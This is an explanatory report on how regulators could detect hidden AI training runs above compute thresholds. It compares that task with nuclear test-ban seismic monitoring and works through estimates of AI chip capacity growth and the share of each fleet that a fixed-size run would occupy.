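# Growing AI computing capacity and the detection of hidden training runs

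## Training runs, compute thresholds and the comparison with nuclear test monitoring

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or a new version of one. Computers pass large amounts of data through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, to improve its outputs. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Lawmakers and researchers have written or proposed rules for runs above a certain amount of computation, which would require a developer to report the run, obtain a licence for it or not carry it out.

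Such a rule is of little use unless someone can check compliance. The person or body that checks is the verifier, and a hidden run is a run above the limit that its operator conceals from the verifier. A hidden run has to blend in with lawful computing, which is mostly commercial and growing quickly. Whether this growth makes runs easier to hide depends partly on arithmetic and partly on what the verifier can measure. Nuclear test bans are a natural comparison because their monitors have listened for forbidden explosions for decades.

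### Counting a run in FLOP

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of computer arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP that go into it. Four quantities multiply to that total:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed of each chip (FLOP per second) × utilisation × time (seconds)

A chip's peak speed is the figure on the manufacturer's data sheet. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts it close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the H100, a common AI chip from Nvidia. No real run reaches the peak, because chips wait for data to arrive from memory and some calculations cannot start until others have finished. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a workload achieves, and the same study gives 20% to 60%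 as the usual range for language models. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives a narrower range of 30% to 50% in its method notes, *Estimation*, for large runs that span many machines.

Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1 405B, for example, on 16,384 H100s. Assuming 40% utilisation, the cluster performed about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP every second and needed about 67 days to reach the model's total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That total comes from a separate method, which requires no knowledge of the hardware. It multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six, because each parameter requires roughly two operations when the model processes a token and four more when the training procedure works out the correction. For Llama, the result is within about 6% of a more detailed count. According to Erben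 and colleagues, the two methods still agree to within a factor of two when outsiders must guess some of the inputs.

An operator can use fewer chips by training for longer. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or about 8,000 for a year. Training usually takes two to four months, and few expect runs ever to last longer than a year, so a threshold in FLOP implies a rough minimum number of chips. This minimum is part of what makes a large run detectable. Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

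What counts as part of a training run is partly a matter of definition. The European Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models (2025) tell developers of the largest models to count the computing used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples they later discard. Developers may leave out evaluations and failed experiments that informed the researchers but contributed nothing to the model. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. Runs slightly below and slightly above a threshold can therefore have the same reported figure, so a verifier can hope to establish only that no run far exceeded the threshold.

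### What a compute threshold is for

A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule bans a training run or requires a licence or report for it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines it for international agreements as the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. On their account, a verifier must therefore watch every combination of chips that could reach that amount.

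Training compute is used as a proxy for what the finished model will be able to do, which is harder to measure. Erben and colleagues give several reasons for accepting this proxy. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, but they can't test a model's abilities until it exists. Outsiders such as cloud companies can in principle check the amount of compute used without seeing the model or its data. And because compute costs money, a rule based on it applies mainly to the developers with the most resources.

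Existing and proposed rules use compute thresholds in quite different ways. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the provider must then notify the Commission and evaluate the model. A much stricter draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would prohibit large runs and require monitoring of medium-sized ones. Operators have more to gain from hiding a run when the rules are stricter.

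### Signal, background and the two kinds of error

Checking compliance with a threshold is a detection problem. In detection, the signal is the trace that a violation leaves, and the background is the legitimate activity or natural noise that can obscure it. A false alarm occurs when the background alone triggers the alarm, and a missed detection occurs when a real violation fails to trigger it. The detection limit is the smallest violation that a monitoring system finds with a stated probability.

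The smallest load an electricity company can detect on its network depends on how much its other customers' demand fluctuates. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines a load of 26 kilowatts, which is about what 16 H100s draw with their cooling, or 20 American households on average. On a substation meter that carries around 1,000 kilowatts, ordinary customers cause jumps of 30 to 53 kilowatts during the day. An alarm set at 20 kilowatts therefore gives false alarms from morning to evening, while one set at 60 largely avoids them but misses the 26-kilowatt load every time. At night the same load is seven to eight times the noise level, and an alarm set at 15 kilowatts should catch it far more easily.

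The company can also lower the daytime limit by installing more meters. On the campus of the California Institute of Technology, Parshall subtracted the readings of downstream meters from the reading of the meter upstream. The remaining noise was 3.6 to 5.3 kilowatts, so a 26-kilowatt jump would be five to seven times as large as the noise, even in working hours. The campus used as much electricity as before, but the observer could explain more of it. For AI chips, the corresponding quantity is the unexplained load, meaning computing that a verifier has measured but cannot match to a declared and checked use.

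A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a test that flagged every workload would catch every training run. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated the power readings of a data center whose operator declared only inference (running a finished model for its users) and did not try to disguise the training. Their method caught at least 96% of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a verifier who tested 1,000 honest workloads could expect about ten false alarms, each of which someone would have to investigate.

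Detection also depends on how long the verifier watches. Against the most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried, the method missed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, it caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Training runs last for months, so a verifier with continuous access can combine many weak observations into a strong one.

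### Explosions and training runs

Monitors of nuclear test bans face the same problem. Underground explosions send waves through the ground, but so do earthquakes, and seismometers record both on top of a constant faint tremor. When the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all tests in early 1963, seismologists could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake, so on-site inspections would have to settle the doubtful cases. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

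The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has not entered into force, but its monitoring system already operates. The system has about 300 stations, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (De Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the system's worldwide detection limit at explosions of about 100 tons of TNT. Baker found no known major failure in its record, which is one reason writers on AI agreements often refer to it.

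The verifier of an AI agreement must pick out a large training run from the ordinary work of data centers, which includes inference, smaller training runs and scientific computing, much as the analysts of a test-ban network must pick out an explosion from seismic noise. Daley points out that a single cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. An explosion is over in moments and its waves cross borders, while a training run goes on for months and leaves most of its traces (network traffic, chip activity, usage logs) inside buildings that belong to the party under suspicion. Daley calls the analogy methodological rather than strategic. It helps verifiers ask how large an undeclared run they must be able to find, with what probability and how soon.

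### The argument in four premises

Set side by side, the two cases suggest a reason for pessimism about AI agreements. It can take the form of an explicit argument:

1. The seismic background is steady.
2. Legitimate AI computing capacity grows fast.
3. The compute threshold stays fixed.
4. The amount of computing that a verifier can miss grows with capacity.

Therefore, a run of threshold size gets easier to hide every year.

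"Easier to hide" is most naturally read as a higher probability of a missed detection at the same false-alarm rate. Let T be the threshold in FLOP, K the computing that the lawful fleet can do in a year, and m the amount that the verifier can miss. In the simplest version, a run of threshold size escapes detection when T is smaller than m. If m is a constant fraction e of K, this happens once K exceeds T/e, as it eventually will with steady growth. Suppose the run would take up 9% of a fleet's yearly capacity, the verifier can miss 2%, and capacity triples each year. The run's share falls to 3% after one year, which is still detectable, and to 1% after two years, when the run escapes detection.

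The conclusion about AI follows from the other three premises alone, without premise 1, the statement about seismic noise. Premise 1 explains why test ban monitors have not met the same difficulty, and so gives a reason to doubt that their good record carries over to AI. It is true only if the natural tremor at the stations and the yearly number of earthquakes, mining blasts and similar disturbances show no lasting upward trend over the life of a treaty. Hourly or seasonal changes would not make it false.

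The claim that legitimate capacity grows fast has to be about operations per year, which depend on both the number of chips and their speed. Spending and electricity use are only indirect evidence. The growth must also happen where somebody might hide a run, since new data centers at one company do little to hide a run on another company's chips.

As computing capacity grows, a training run at a fixed FLOP threshold takes up a smaller share of the total. That share would stay the same if legislators or treaty parties raised the threshold in step with capacity, and would shrink even faster if they lowered it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of thresholds, already urges giving regulators the power to change them quickly, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing that a given capability requires.

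Premise 4 concerns the verifier's errors, and it does not follow from the growth of the fleet. It would be true if every meter misread by the same percentage in the same direction, or if inspectors examined a fixed number of chips regardless of the fleet's size, but not if the verifier's uncertainty stayed at a fixed number of FLOP. A shrinking share of the fleet is not enough to hide a run, since a run that falls from 9% to 1% may remain visible to a verifier who can account for all but 0.1% of the rest. But a run of fixed size can become easier to hide even if the errors grow more slowly than the fleet. If capacity quadruples and the missable amount only doubles, hiding the run still gets easier, though more slowly than the simple version of the argument implies.

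### A run inside the monitored fleet and a run on unmonitored chips

A hidden run can take place in two settings, each with a different background. The monitored fleet consists of the chips their owners have declared to a verifier and opened to checks. Much of it would belong to the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data-center fleets (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). To hide a run there, an operator must pass it off as other work or understate its size, and the background is everything else the fleet does. The verifier's main tool is compute accounting, which compares the computing the fleet could have done with the uses declared for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the aim: a data center has to demonstrate that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

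Unmonitored chips are those whose location or owner the verifier does not know. The verifier has no declarations to check and must first find the chips among ordinary buildings, electricity use and hardware trade. These chips may be numerous. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count in which researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them, which leaves 4.5 million untraced. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats finding unmonitored chips and checking monitored ones as separate goals. Nuclear history supports this distinction, since Baker notes that an inspection system designed around declared nuclear facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The four-premise argument applies most directly to monitored chips, where a hidden run takes place amid a growing amount of lawful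 work. For unmonitored chips, growth helps the evader only if the number of chips that escape tracking also grows.

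## Seismic noise and the smallest explosion a test ban can detect

The ground trembles constantly, and most of this tremor comes from the sea. Ocean swell presses on the shallow seafloor near coasts and shakes it at the rhythm of the waves, roughly once every 14 seconds. Waves that meet head-on produce a stronger tremor at twice that frequency. Seismologists call both kinds microseisms, and they are strong even deep inside the continents, according to the review *Natural and Anthropogenic Sources of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasonic Waves*. Wind, traffic and industry add faster vibrations, which weaken with distance from their source.

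The argument's first premise is that this background noise is steady. For a test ban, its steadiness matters mainly at the frequencies where explosions show up. P-waves, which push and pull the ground in the direction they travel, are the first waves from an underground explosion to reach a distant station. From thousands of kilometres away they are clearest at around 1 hertz (one cycle per second), so monitors filter out the much slower vibrations from ocean swell and compare the signal with the noise that remains.

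### From ground noise to magnitude

A seismometer records ground motion continuously, and analysts split the record by frequency to measure the noise power in each band. Gaebler and Ceranna (2021), in *Performance of the International Monitoring System Seismic Network*, used such measurements from the test ban treaty's own stations to work out what the network can detect. Between 0.8 and 2.2 hertz, a station in Germany and one in Antarctica had noise levels of about −155 decibels, compared with −130 on an exposed island in the Pacific. The 25-decibel difference means the noise amplitude on the island was about 18 times as large.

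A signal has to exceed the noise by some margin before it counts as a detection. Gaebler and Ceranna write the smallest usable amplitude at a station as

D = S × V / √N

where V is the amplitude of the noise, S the required signal-to-noise ratio (they use 3) and N the number of sensors at the station. Many stations are arrays, groups of sensors spread over several kilometres or more. When analysts line up the sensors' records and add them together, the signal builds up while the noise partly cancels. A 16-sensor array can in theory pick up a signal a quarter as large as a single sensor could. The real gain is somewhat smaller, as Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, points out.

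Seismologists then convert the amplitude into a body-wave magnitude (mb). This is the base-10 logarithm of the amplitude divided by the wave's period, plus a correction for the distance the wave has travelled. One unit of magnitude therefore means a tenfold difference in amplitude. Doubling the noise at a station raises its smallest detectable magnitude by 0.3, and a 16-sensor array lowers it by up to 0.6.

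Analysts need arrival times from several stations to locate an event. Gaebler and Ceranna calculated the smallest magnitude each station could detect at every point on a world grid, and took the third-lowest value at each point as the network's limit there. Noise from a new road beside one station would hardly change that limit as long as three quiet stations remained within range.

### From magnitude to kilotons

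The formula that links magnitude to explosive yield appears in the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a technical assessment for the US government:

mb = A + B × log₁₀ Y

Y is the yield in kilotons of TNT. A depends mostly on how well the rock carries P-waves. It is 4.45 for the old Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan and for Lop Nor in China, but 4.05 for Nevada, where the waves lose more of their strength. B is 0.75 for tests above about one kiloton, which testers buried deeper as the yield increased, and the National Research Council uses 1.0 for explosions below magnitude 4. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, for which the formula gives magnitude 6.1 in Kazakhstan. The largest Soviet explosions under that treaty also measured about 6.1, according to the Council's *Research Required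 to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997).

An explosion of magnitude 3.8 in rock like that of Kazakhstan has a yield of 0.22 kilotons, or 220 tons of TNT, because log₁₀ Y is 3.8 − 4.45 = −0.65. In rock like Nevada's, the same magnitude corresponds to 560 tons.

Since B is 1 for small explosions, the smallest detectable yield is proportional to the amplitude of the noise. If the noise doubles, a tester can hide an explosion twice as large. Under the fourth premise, the amount of computing that a monitor can miss likewise grows in proportion to the background.

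### The limit in different parts of the world

In late 2007, with 38 of its 50 primary seismic stations sending data, the treaty's International Monitoring System had a 90% chance of detecting and locating a magnitude 3.8 event anywhere in the world. For Asia, Europe and North Africa, the National Research Council gives a detection limit of magnitude 3.4, which corresponds to an explosion of 90 tons in rock that carries seismic waves well, or 220 tons in rock that carries them poorly. Seismic coverage is weakest in the southern oceans, where underwater microphones compensate for much of the gap.

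In February 2026 the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which runs the network, gave a more cautious limit of about 500 tons, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb (CTBTO, 2026). It also noted that the network had detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The 500-ton limit is close to the Council's worldwide value for poorly conducting rock. The 100 tons that de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues give as a worldwide limit fits only the well-covered regions.

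Other estimates also suggest that a treaty party would be safer relying on a detection limit of 500 tons than on one of 90. Gaebler and Ceranna calculated average limits of magnitude 3.9 for the northern hemisphere and 4.2 for the southern, though they expect the network to do better in practice. Kitov examined the events the treaty organization had listed. Earthquakes become about ten times as common with each drop of one magnitude, so if a catalogue contains fewer small events than this pattern implies, some must be missing. Around Lop Nor, the shortfall begins at about magnitude 4.0, or 350 tons.

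### How steady the noise is

Ocean microseisms have become slightly stronger. In *Increasing ocean wave energy observed in Earth's seismic wavefield*, Aster, Ringler and colleagues (2023) tracked them at 52 stations worldwide from the late 1980s to August 2022. They removed the periods after larger earthquakes, smoothed the record over two months, subtracted the seasonal cycle and fitted a straight line to the rest. The microseisms strengthened at 41 stations and weakened at eight. They inferred that the energy of waves near the coasts had risen by 0.27% a year over the whole period and by 0.35% a year since 2000. The stations are concentrated around the North Atlantic, where the increase was large, so the true worldwide average increase may be lower.

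Their record covers about 34 years. A longer record, from seismometers at Berkeley in California, covers 1931 to 2021 and also shows a lasting increase, according to *Studies of Geosphere Interactions by Means of Laser Interference Complex*.

Wave energy is growing far more slowly than AI computing capacity. At 0.35% a year, it takes about two centuries to double, whereas computing capacity that triples in a year grows by 0.35% in about 28 hours. Because energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, the noise amplitude would rise by about 19% in a century. If the noise around 1 hertz followed this trend, a detection limit of 500 tons would rise to about 595 tons in that time. If the noise amplitude instead tripled every year, the formula for larger tests would put the limit at about 7 kilotons after two years and 32 kilotons after three, about twice the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

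This evidence has a gap, however, because Aster and colleagues measured waves with periods of 14 to 20 seconds, more than ten times as long as those in the band that Gaebler and Ceranna used. In that band, Gaebler and Ceranna compared every hour of an average day in each month of 2013 and found no significant daily or seasonal change in the network's limit, but one year of data is too short to show a slow trend.

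Human activity is the most likely source of growth in seismic noise at higher frequencies. During the pandemic lockdowns, high-frequency noise fell by up to 50% for months. *Global quieting of high-frequency seismic noise* (Lecocq, Hicks and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the longest and most prominent worldwide reduction in human-made seismic noise on record. The drop was greatest at surface stations in populated areas, and it tracked independent measurements of how much people moved around. Part of the seismic background therefore depends on the economy, and a station in a growing city will probably get noisier.

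This has a limited effect on the treaty's network. Traffic and factories make more noise by day than at night, but the network's detection limit showed no daily cycle in 2013. Its operators can also place sensors far from towns or in boreholes. A new factory raises the noise only at nearby stations, and the network needs only three good stations. The background noise is not perfectly steady, but the drift seismologists have measured is too slow to matter over the life of a treaty.

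### What moves the limit

The detection limit has mostly fallen over the past few decades. The network had three certified stations of all types in October 2000 and 264 in February 2011. By February 2026, the CTBTO had certified 307 of the 337 planned facilities. The last few seismic stations will lower the worldwide average limit only slightly, since Gaebler and Ceranna estimate that operating 44 of the 50 primary stations instead of all 50 raises it by less than 0.05 units of magnitude. Even with half the primary stations out of service, the limit would rise by only about 0.2 units, making the smallest detectable explosion about 1.6 times as large.

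Stations closer to the source have made a bigger difference. Until the 1990s, monitors worked mostly with waves recorded more than about 2,000 kilometres away. Waves recorded within 1,600 kilometres are stronger but pass through the complicated upper layers of the Earth, and seismologists first had to learn how each region distorts them. The National Research Council says this work made monitoring up to ten times more sensitive in many continental areas. It puts the detection limit at about 20 tons in countries of particular concern to the United States, for explosions that nobody has tried to muffle.

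Better processing can detect weaker signals with the same stations. The standard method registers a detection when the average strength of the last few moments of a record exceeds that of a longer stretch before it by a set ratio. Waveform cross-correlation also takes account of the signal's shape, by sliding the recording of an earlier event along the new record and looking for a match. In computer-generated noise, it can find a signal with a tenth of the noise's amplitude. Kitov estimates that it lowers the detection threshold by about a factor of ten, but the method needs an earlier event from nearly the same place, and real noise is less random than simulated noise.

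On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

A large earthquake can also raise the limit temporarily, because its waves keep arriving at stations all over the world long after the first shock and make a small explosion hard to pick out. The treaty organization's software estimates the limit every ten seconds, and *Interactive Event Detection Assessment of the International Monitoring System* (Kværna, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) shows how the estimate changes after large earthquakes. After a magnitude 6.5 earthquake near the Arctic island of Jan Mayen in March 2025, the limit at four former test sites was significantly higher for about half an hour. After the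 magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka that July, the largest anywhere since 2011, the network was much less sensitive around the epicentre for several hours, partly because of the aftershocks.

To exploit such an interval, a tester would need to have a device already underground and wait for an earthquake that nobody can predict. The verifier would also know afterwards exactly when and where the network had been less sensitive. These episodes widen the gap in coverage only temporarily.

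### Mine blasts and events below the limit

The seismic background from mine blasts does depend on industry. Mining companies set off several million tons of chemical explosives a year, according to the National Research Council. Earthquakes are far more numerous, but analysts can often rule them out by their depth or their stronger sideways-shaking waves. A mine blast is harder to rule out from its waves alone because, like a nuclear test, it is a shallow explosion.

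If mining doubled, analysts would mainly have more events to explain and more false alarms. The tremor between blasts at a distant station would stay much the same. The extra blasts would help a tester hide only if the test took place at a busy mine and passed for one of its ordinary blasts. According to the National Research Council, an earlier expert committee found only two plausible ways to evade detection, which were disguising the test as a mine blast and muffling it in a large underground cavity. The committee judged both difficult, with a significant chance of discovery except at very low yields.

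In 2026 US officials accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test at Lop Nor on 22 June 2020. They put its magnitude at about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. An explosion in ordinary contact with hard rock would need a yield of about 20 tons to produce that magnitude, but a tester who muffled the waves tenfold could have set off 200 tons. The network had recorded two tiny events 12 seconds apart. The CTBTO (2026) replied that both were far below its limit of 500 tons and that it could not establish their cause from these data alone.

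Kitov used cross-correlation to search three days of records from the area and found 30 candidate events, while the official bulletin listed one. Their timing suggests that most came from open-pit mines and other industry. Lowering the detection limit therefore reveals more industrial blasts, and each needs an explanation. To determine whether an event was a nuclear test, a verifier needs either an on-site inspection, which is not available until the treaty enters into force, or evidence of radioactive gases such as xenon, which civilian nuclear plants also release.

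### A limit that stays valid

Because the noise changes so little, experts could predict how well the network would work. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) mapped the detection limits expected from the complete primary network when much of the network did not yet exist. The limits for Europe, Asia, North America and North Africa were magnitude 3.5 to 3, or lower. Five years later, the limit in these regions was 3.4, with 12 of the 50 stations not yet working.

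Such a forecast lets a government decide before it signs whether explosions below 500 tons would matter to its security. If it decides they would not, later growth in the world economy gives it little reason to reconsider. As long as the operators maintain the stations, better instruments and methods can only lower the detection limit it relied on.

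## Growth of AI computing capacity and the shrinking share of a fixed-size run

Nobody could make such a long-lived forecast for AI computing. By Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, chip companies had sold AI chips with the combined capacity of about 1.6 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2023, and about 20 million by the end of 2025. So the argument's second premise, that legitimate capacity grows fast, is true on any reasonable reading. But calculating how quickly a fixed-size run's share shrinks requires a specific growth rate, and the published figures measure different things. Some count chips sold and others chips in operation, and some cover the whole stock while others cover only the latest quarter's additions.

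### Chips sold and chips in operation

Chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales, so every world total is an estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and draws on company accounts, analysts' reports and the press. Most of the 90% intervals for individual entries span a factor of about two. Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon.

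The 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 are chips sold, and fewer were running. Nvidia and the other vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, who may only assemble servers. The servers must still be shipped on and installed. The cloud company CoreWeave put its installation time at about three months in May 2025, and at a matter of weeks later that year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) therefore estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if the delay between sale and operation was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

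The lower figures are the relevant ones for hiding a training run, because a hidden run cannot blend in with chips that are still in crates and doing no lawful work.

The totals also don't subtract retired chips, but this makes little difference. Chips sold before 2024 made up about 8% of the total at the end of 2025. Scrapping all of them would have removed less capacity than the world was then adding in two months.

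### The stock and what the industry adds to it

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to sales of about 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2023 and 5.3 million in 2024. The 2023 figure covers only Nvidia and Google, which made nearly all AI chips at the time. In 2025 the industry added about 13 to 14 million more. The total stock roughly tripled that year, and additions were about 2.7 times those of 2024.

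Epoch AI has published two estimates of how fast newly added capacity is growing. In January 2026 it fitted a line to quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), or a doubling every seven months. It described this as the growth of global computing capacity, although the fit used sales per quarter. In October 2026 Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found slower growth since 2024, of about 2.5 times a year, or a doubling about every nine months. The difference comes mostly from 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush to buy H100s and additions grew about sixfold.

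A doubling of additions every nine months is not quite the same as a doubling of the stock. If S is the stock at the end of a year, A the amount added during that year and g the yearly growth of additions, then the stock grows over the next year by a factor of

1 + g × A / S

At the end of 2025, A was about two thirds of S. With g at 2.5, the stock would grow about 2.6 times in 2026, to more than 50 million H100-equivalents sold. Epoch AI's Jason Li separately found the same growth in computing capacity over a year, 2.6 times, in November 2026. If additions grow at a steady rate for several years, the stock ends up growing at the same rate. The distinction between the two rates matters a great deal when additions slow down, because the stock keeps growing even if sales are flat.

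Growth may have slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI sees some sign of this, but the effect is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, shows up in the sales figures. There is no lull in shipments of Google's chips. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is slightly more than all five designers together sold in the last quarter of 2024.

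### Who owns the capacity

The second premise depends on growth in the places where somebody might hide a run, which a world total doesn't show. Most of the growth was at the hyperscalers. Epoch AI calculates that these five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Applied to the totals for chips sold, these shares imply that the hyperscalers' capacity grew about ninefold in less than two years, from about 1.6 million H100-equivalents to about 14 million. Everyone else's combined capacity grew more than sixfold, from about 0.9 million to nearly 6 million, so the premise holds for both groups.

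Google owns the most AI computing capacity, about 5 million H100-equivalents or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Meta owns about 2.3 million. Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled chips or computing they rent abroad. Estimates from customs records, which track where chips end up, put China's share of the capacity since 2022 at about 10% and the United States' share at 72%.

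Companies often use chips they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists rented chips under the cloud company. A hidden run on rented chips therefore uses part of both the cloud company's fleet and the renter's, and it takes up a much larger share of the smaller fleet.

The computing capacity of single buildings and campuses has grown at least as fast as that of whole companies. In August 2024 the largest AI data center in the world had the capacity of about 80,000 H100s. Epoch AI found from satellite images and permits that the record has since doubled about every seven months. According to its *Trends in AI*, the record had reached 1.5 million H100-equivalents by November 2026, at the Colossus 2 site in Memphis, owned by SpaceX's AI division. Meta expects to pass this at its Hyperion site, which should reach 3.7 million by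 January 2028.

### The share of a run at 10²⁶ FLOP

Dividing the threshold by the computing that a whole fleet can do while the run lasts gives the run's share:

share = threshold (FLOP) / (capacity × peak speed × utilisation × time)

Capacity is the fleet's size in H100-equivalents, peak speed is for one H100, and time is the run's duration in seconds. Because the same utilisation applies to the run and the fleet, the share is the fraction of the fleet's chips that the run uses.

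At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 8,000 H100-equivalents to finish in a year, or about 32,000 to finish in 90 days. Both figures assume that the chips compute in the 16-bit number format.

A run on 32,000 H100-equivalents would use 0.2% of the 16 million that were probably in operation at the end of 2025, or 0.27% if only 12 million were running. The following table also assumes a run of 90 days at 40% utilisation, and varies the threshold by factors of ten.

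| Fleet | H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chips the run needs* | | 320 | 3,200 | 32,000 | 320,000 |
| World, in operation, end of 2025 | 16 million | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Google, owned, end of 2025 | 5 million | 0.006% | 0.06% | 0.6% | 6% |
| Largest single site, November 2026 | 1.5 million | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 21% |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 18% |
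| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 386,000 | 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% | 83% |
| OpenAI, end of 2023 | 103,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 31% | more than the fleet |

Whether a training run disappears in the growing fleet of AI chips depends on the size of the run and on which fleet it is compared with. At the end of 2025, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would have used a few hundred chips out of millions, while a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would still have taken almost a fifth of OpenAI's computing capacity for three months. Two years earlier, the larger run would have taken OpenAI more than nine months, even with every chip it had.

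The share also depends on the period measured. The table gives each run's share of the computing done while it is under way. If a verifier instead adds up a whole year of computing, the 10²⁶ FLOP run takes only 0.05% of the world's total, since its 32,000 chips do lawful work for the other nine months. An operator can get the same low share in every month by using 8,000 chips for the whole year. Training normally takes two to four months, so this delays the result, and stretching the run cannot lower the share much further.

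Utilisation has a limited effect on the run's share of the 16 million chips. At 30% utilisation, the run needs about 43,000 chips for 90 days, or 0.27% of the total. At 50%, it needs about 26,000, or 0.16%. At the extremes of 20% and 60%, the share is only 0.4% and 0.13%. A skilled operator who doubles utilisation halves the share, about the same reduction as nine months of growth in computing capacity.

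The number format can have an equally large effect. Chips usually perform about twice as many operations per second on numbers with half as many bits, and Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents in 8-bit operations because it believes the major laboratories now train with them. An operator who trains in the 8-bit format at the same utilisation can perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days with 16,000 chips, or 0.1% of the world's operating capacity. If a rule does not specify how to count operations of different precision, its threshold corresponds to two different amounts of hardware, depending on the format used.

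### OpenAI's fleet from 2023 to 2025

A hidden training run takes place in someone's computing fleet, and OpenAI has documented its own growth better than any other company. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), reported that its data centers had an electrical capacity of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of three successive years.

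Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch converted these figures into numbers of chips. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia hardware and rents it on long contracts, so Epoch assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had sold half a quarter to two quarters earlier. Epoch then divided the power by what each type of chip draws in its server, plus an allowance for other equipment. By this method, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, while a later GB200-type chip needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s. OpenAI's electrical capacity about tripled each year, and because the newer chips do more per watt, its computing capacity about quadrupled.

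Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that the company's fleet was about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have occupied roughly 31%, 8% and 2% of the fleet on those dates. Such a run would have been the company's main project in 2023 but only a medium-sized one two years later.

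The errors in these percentages are well under a factor of two, too small to change the trend, since the share fell about 17-fold in two years. OpenAI rounded its figures to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, and for 2023 this alone could shift the fleet estimate by a quarter in either direction, putting the share anywhere between about 25% and 42%. For 2025, the 90% interval runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, or shares of 2.6% and 1.5%. Epoch AI also made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing. It was almost the same for 2025, at 1.64 million, but higher for 2024, at about 506,000, which would lower that year's share from 8% to 6%.

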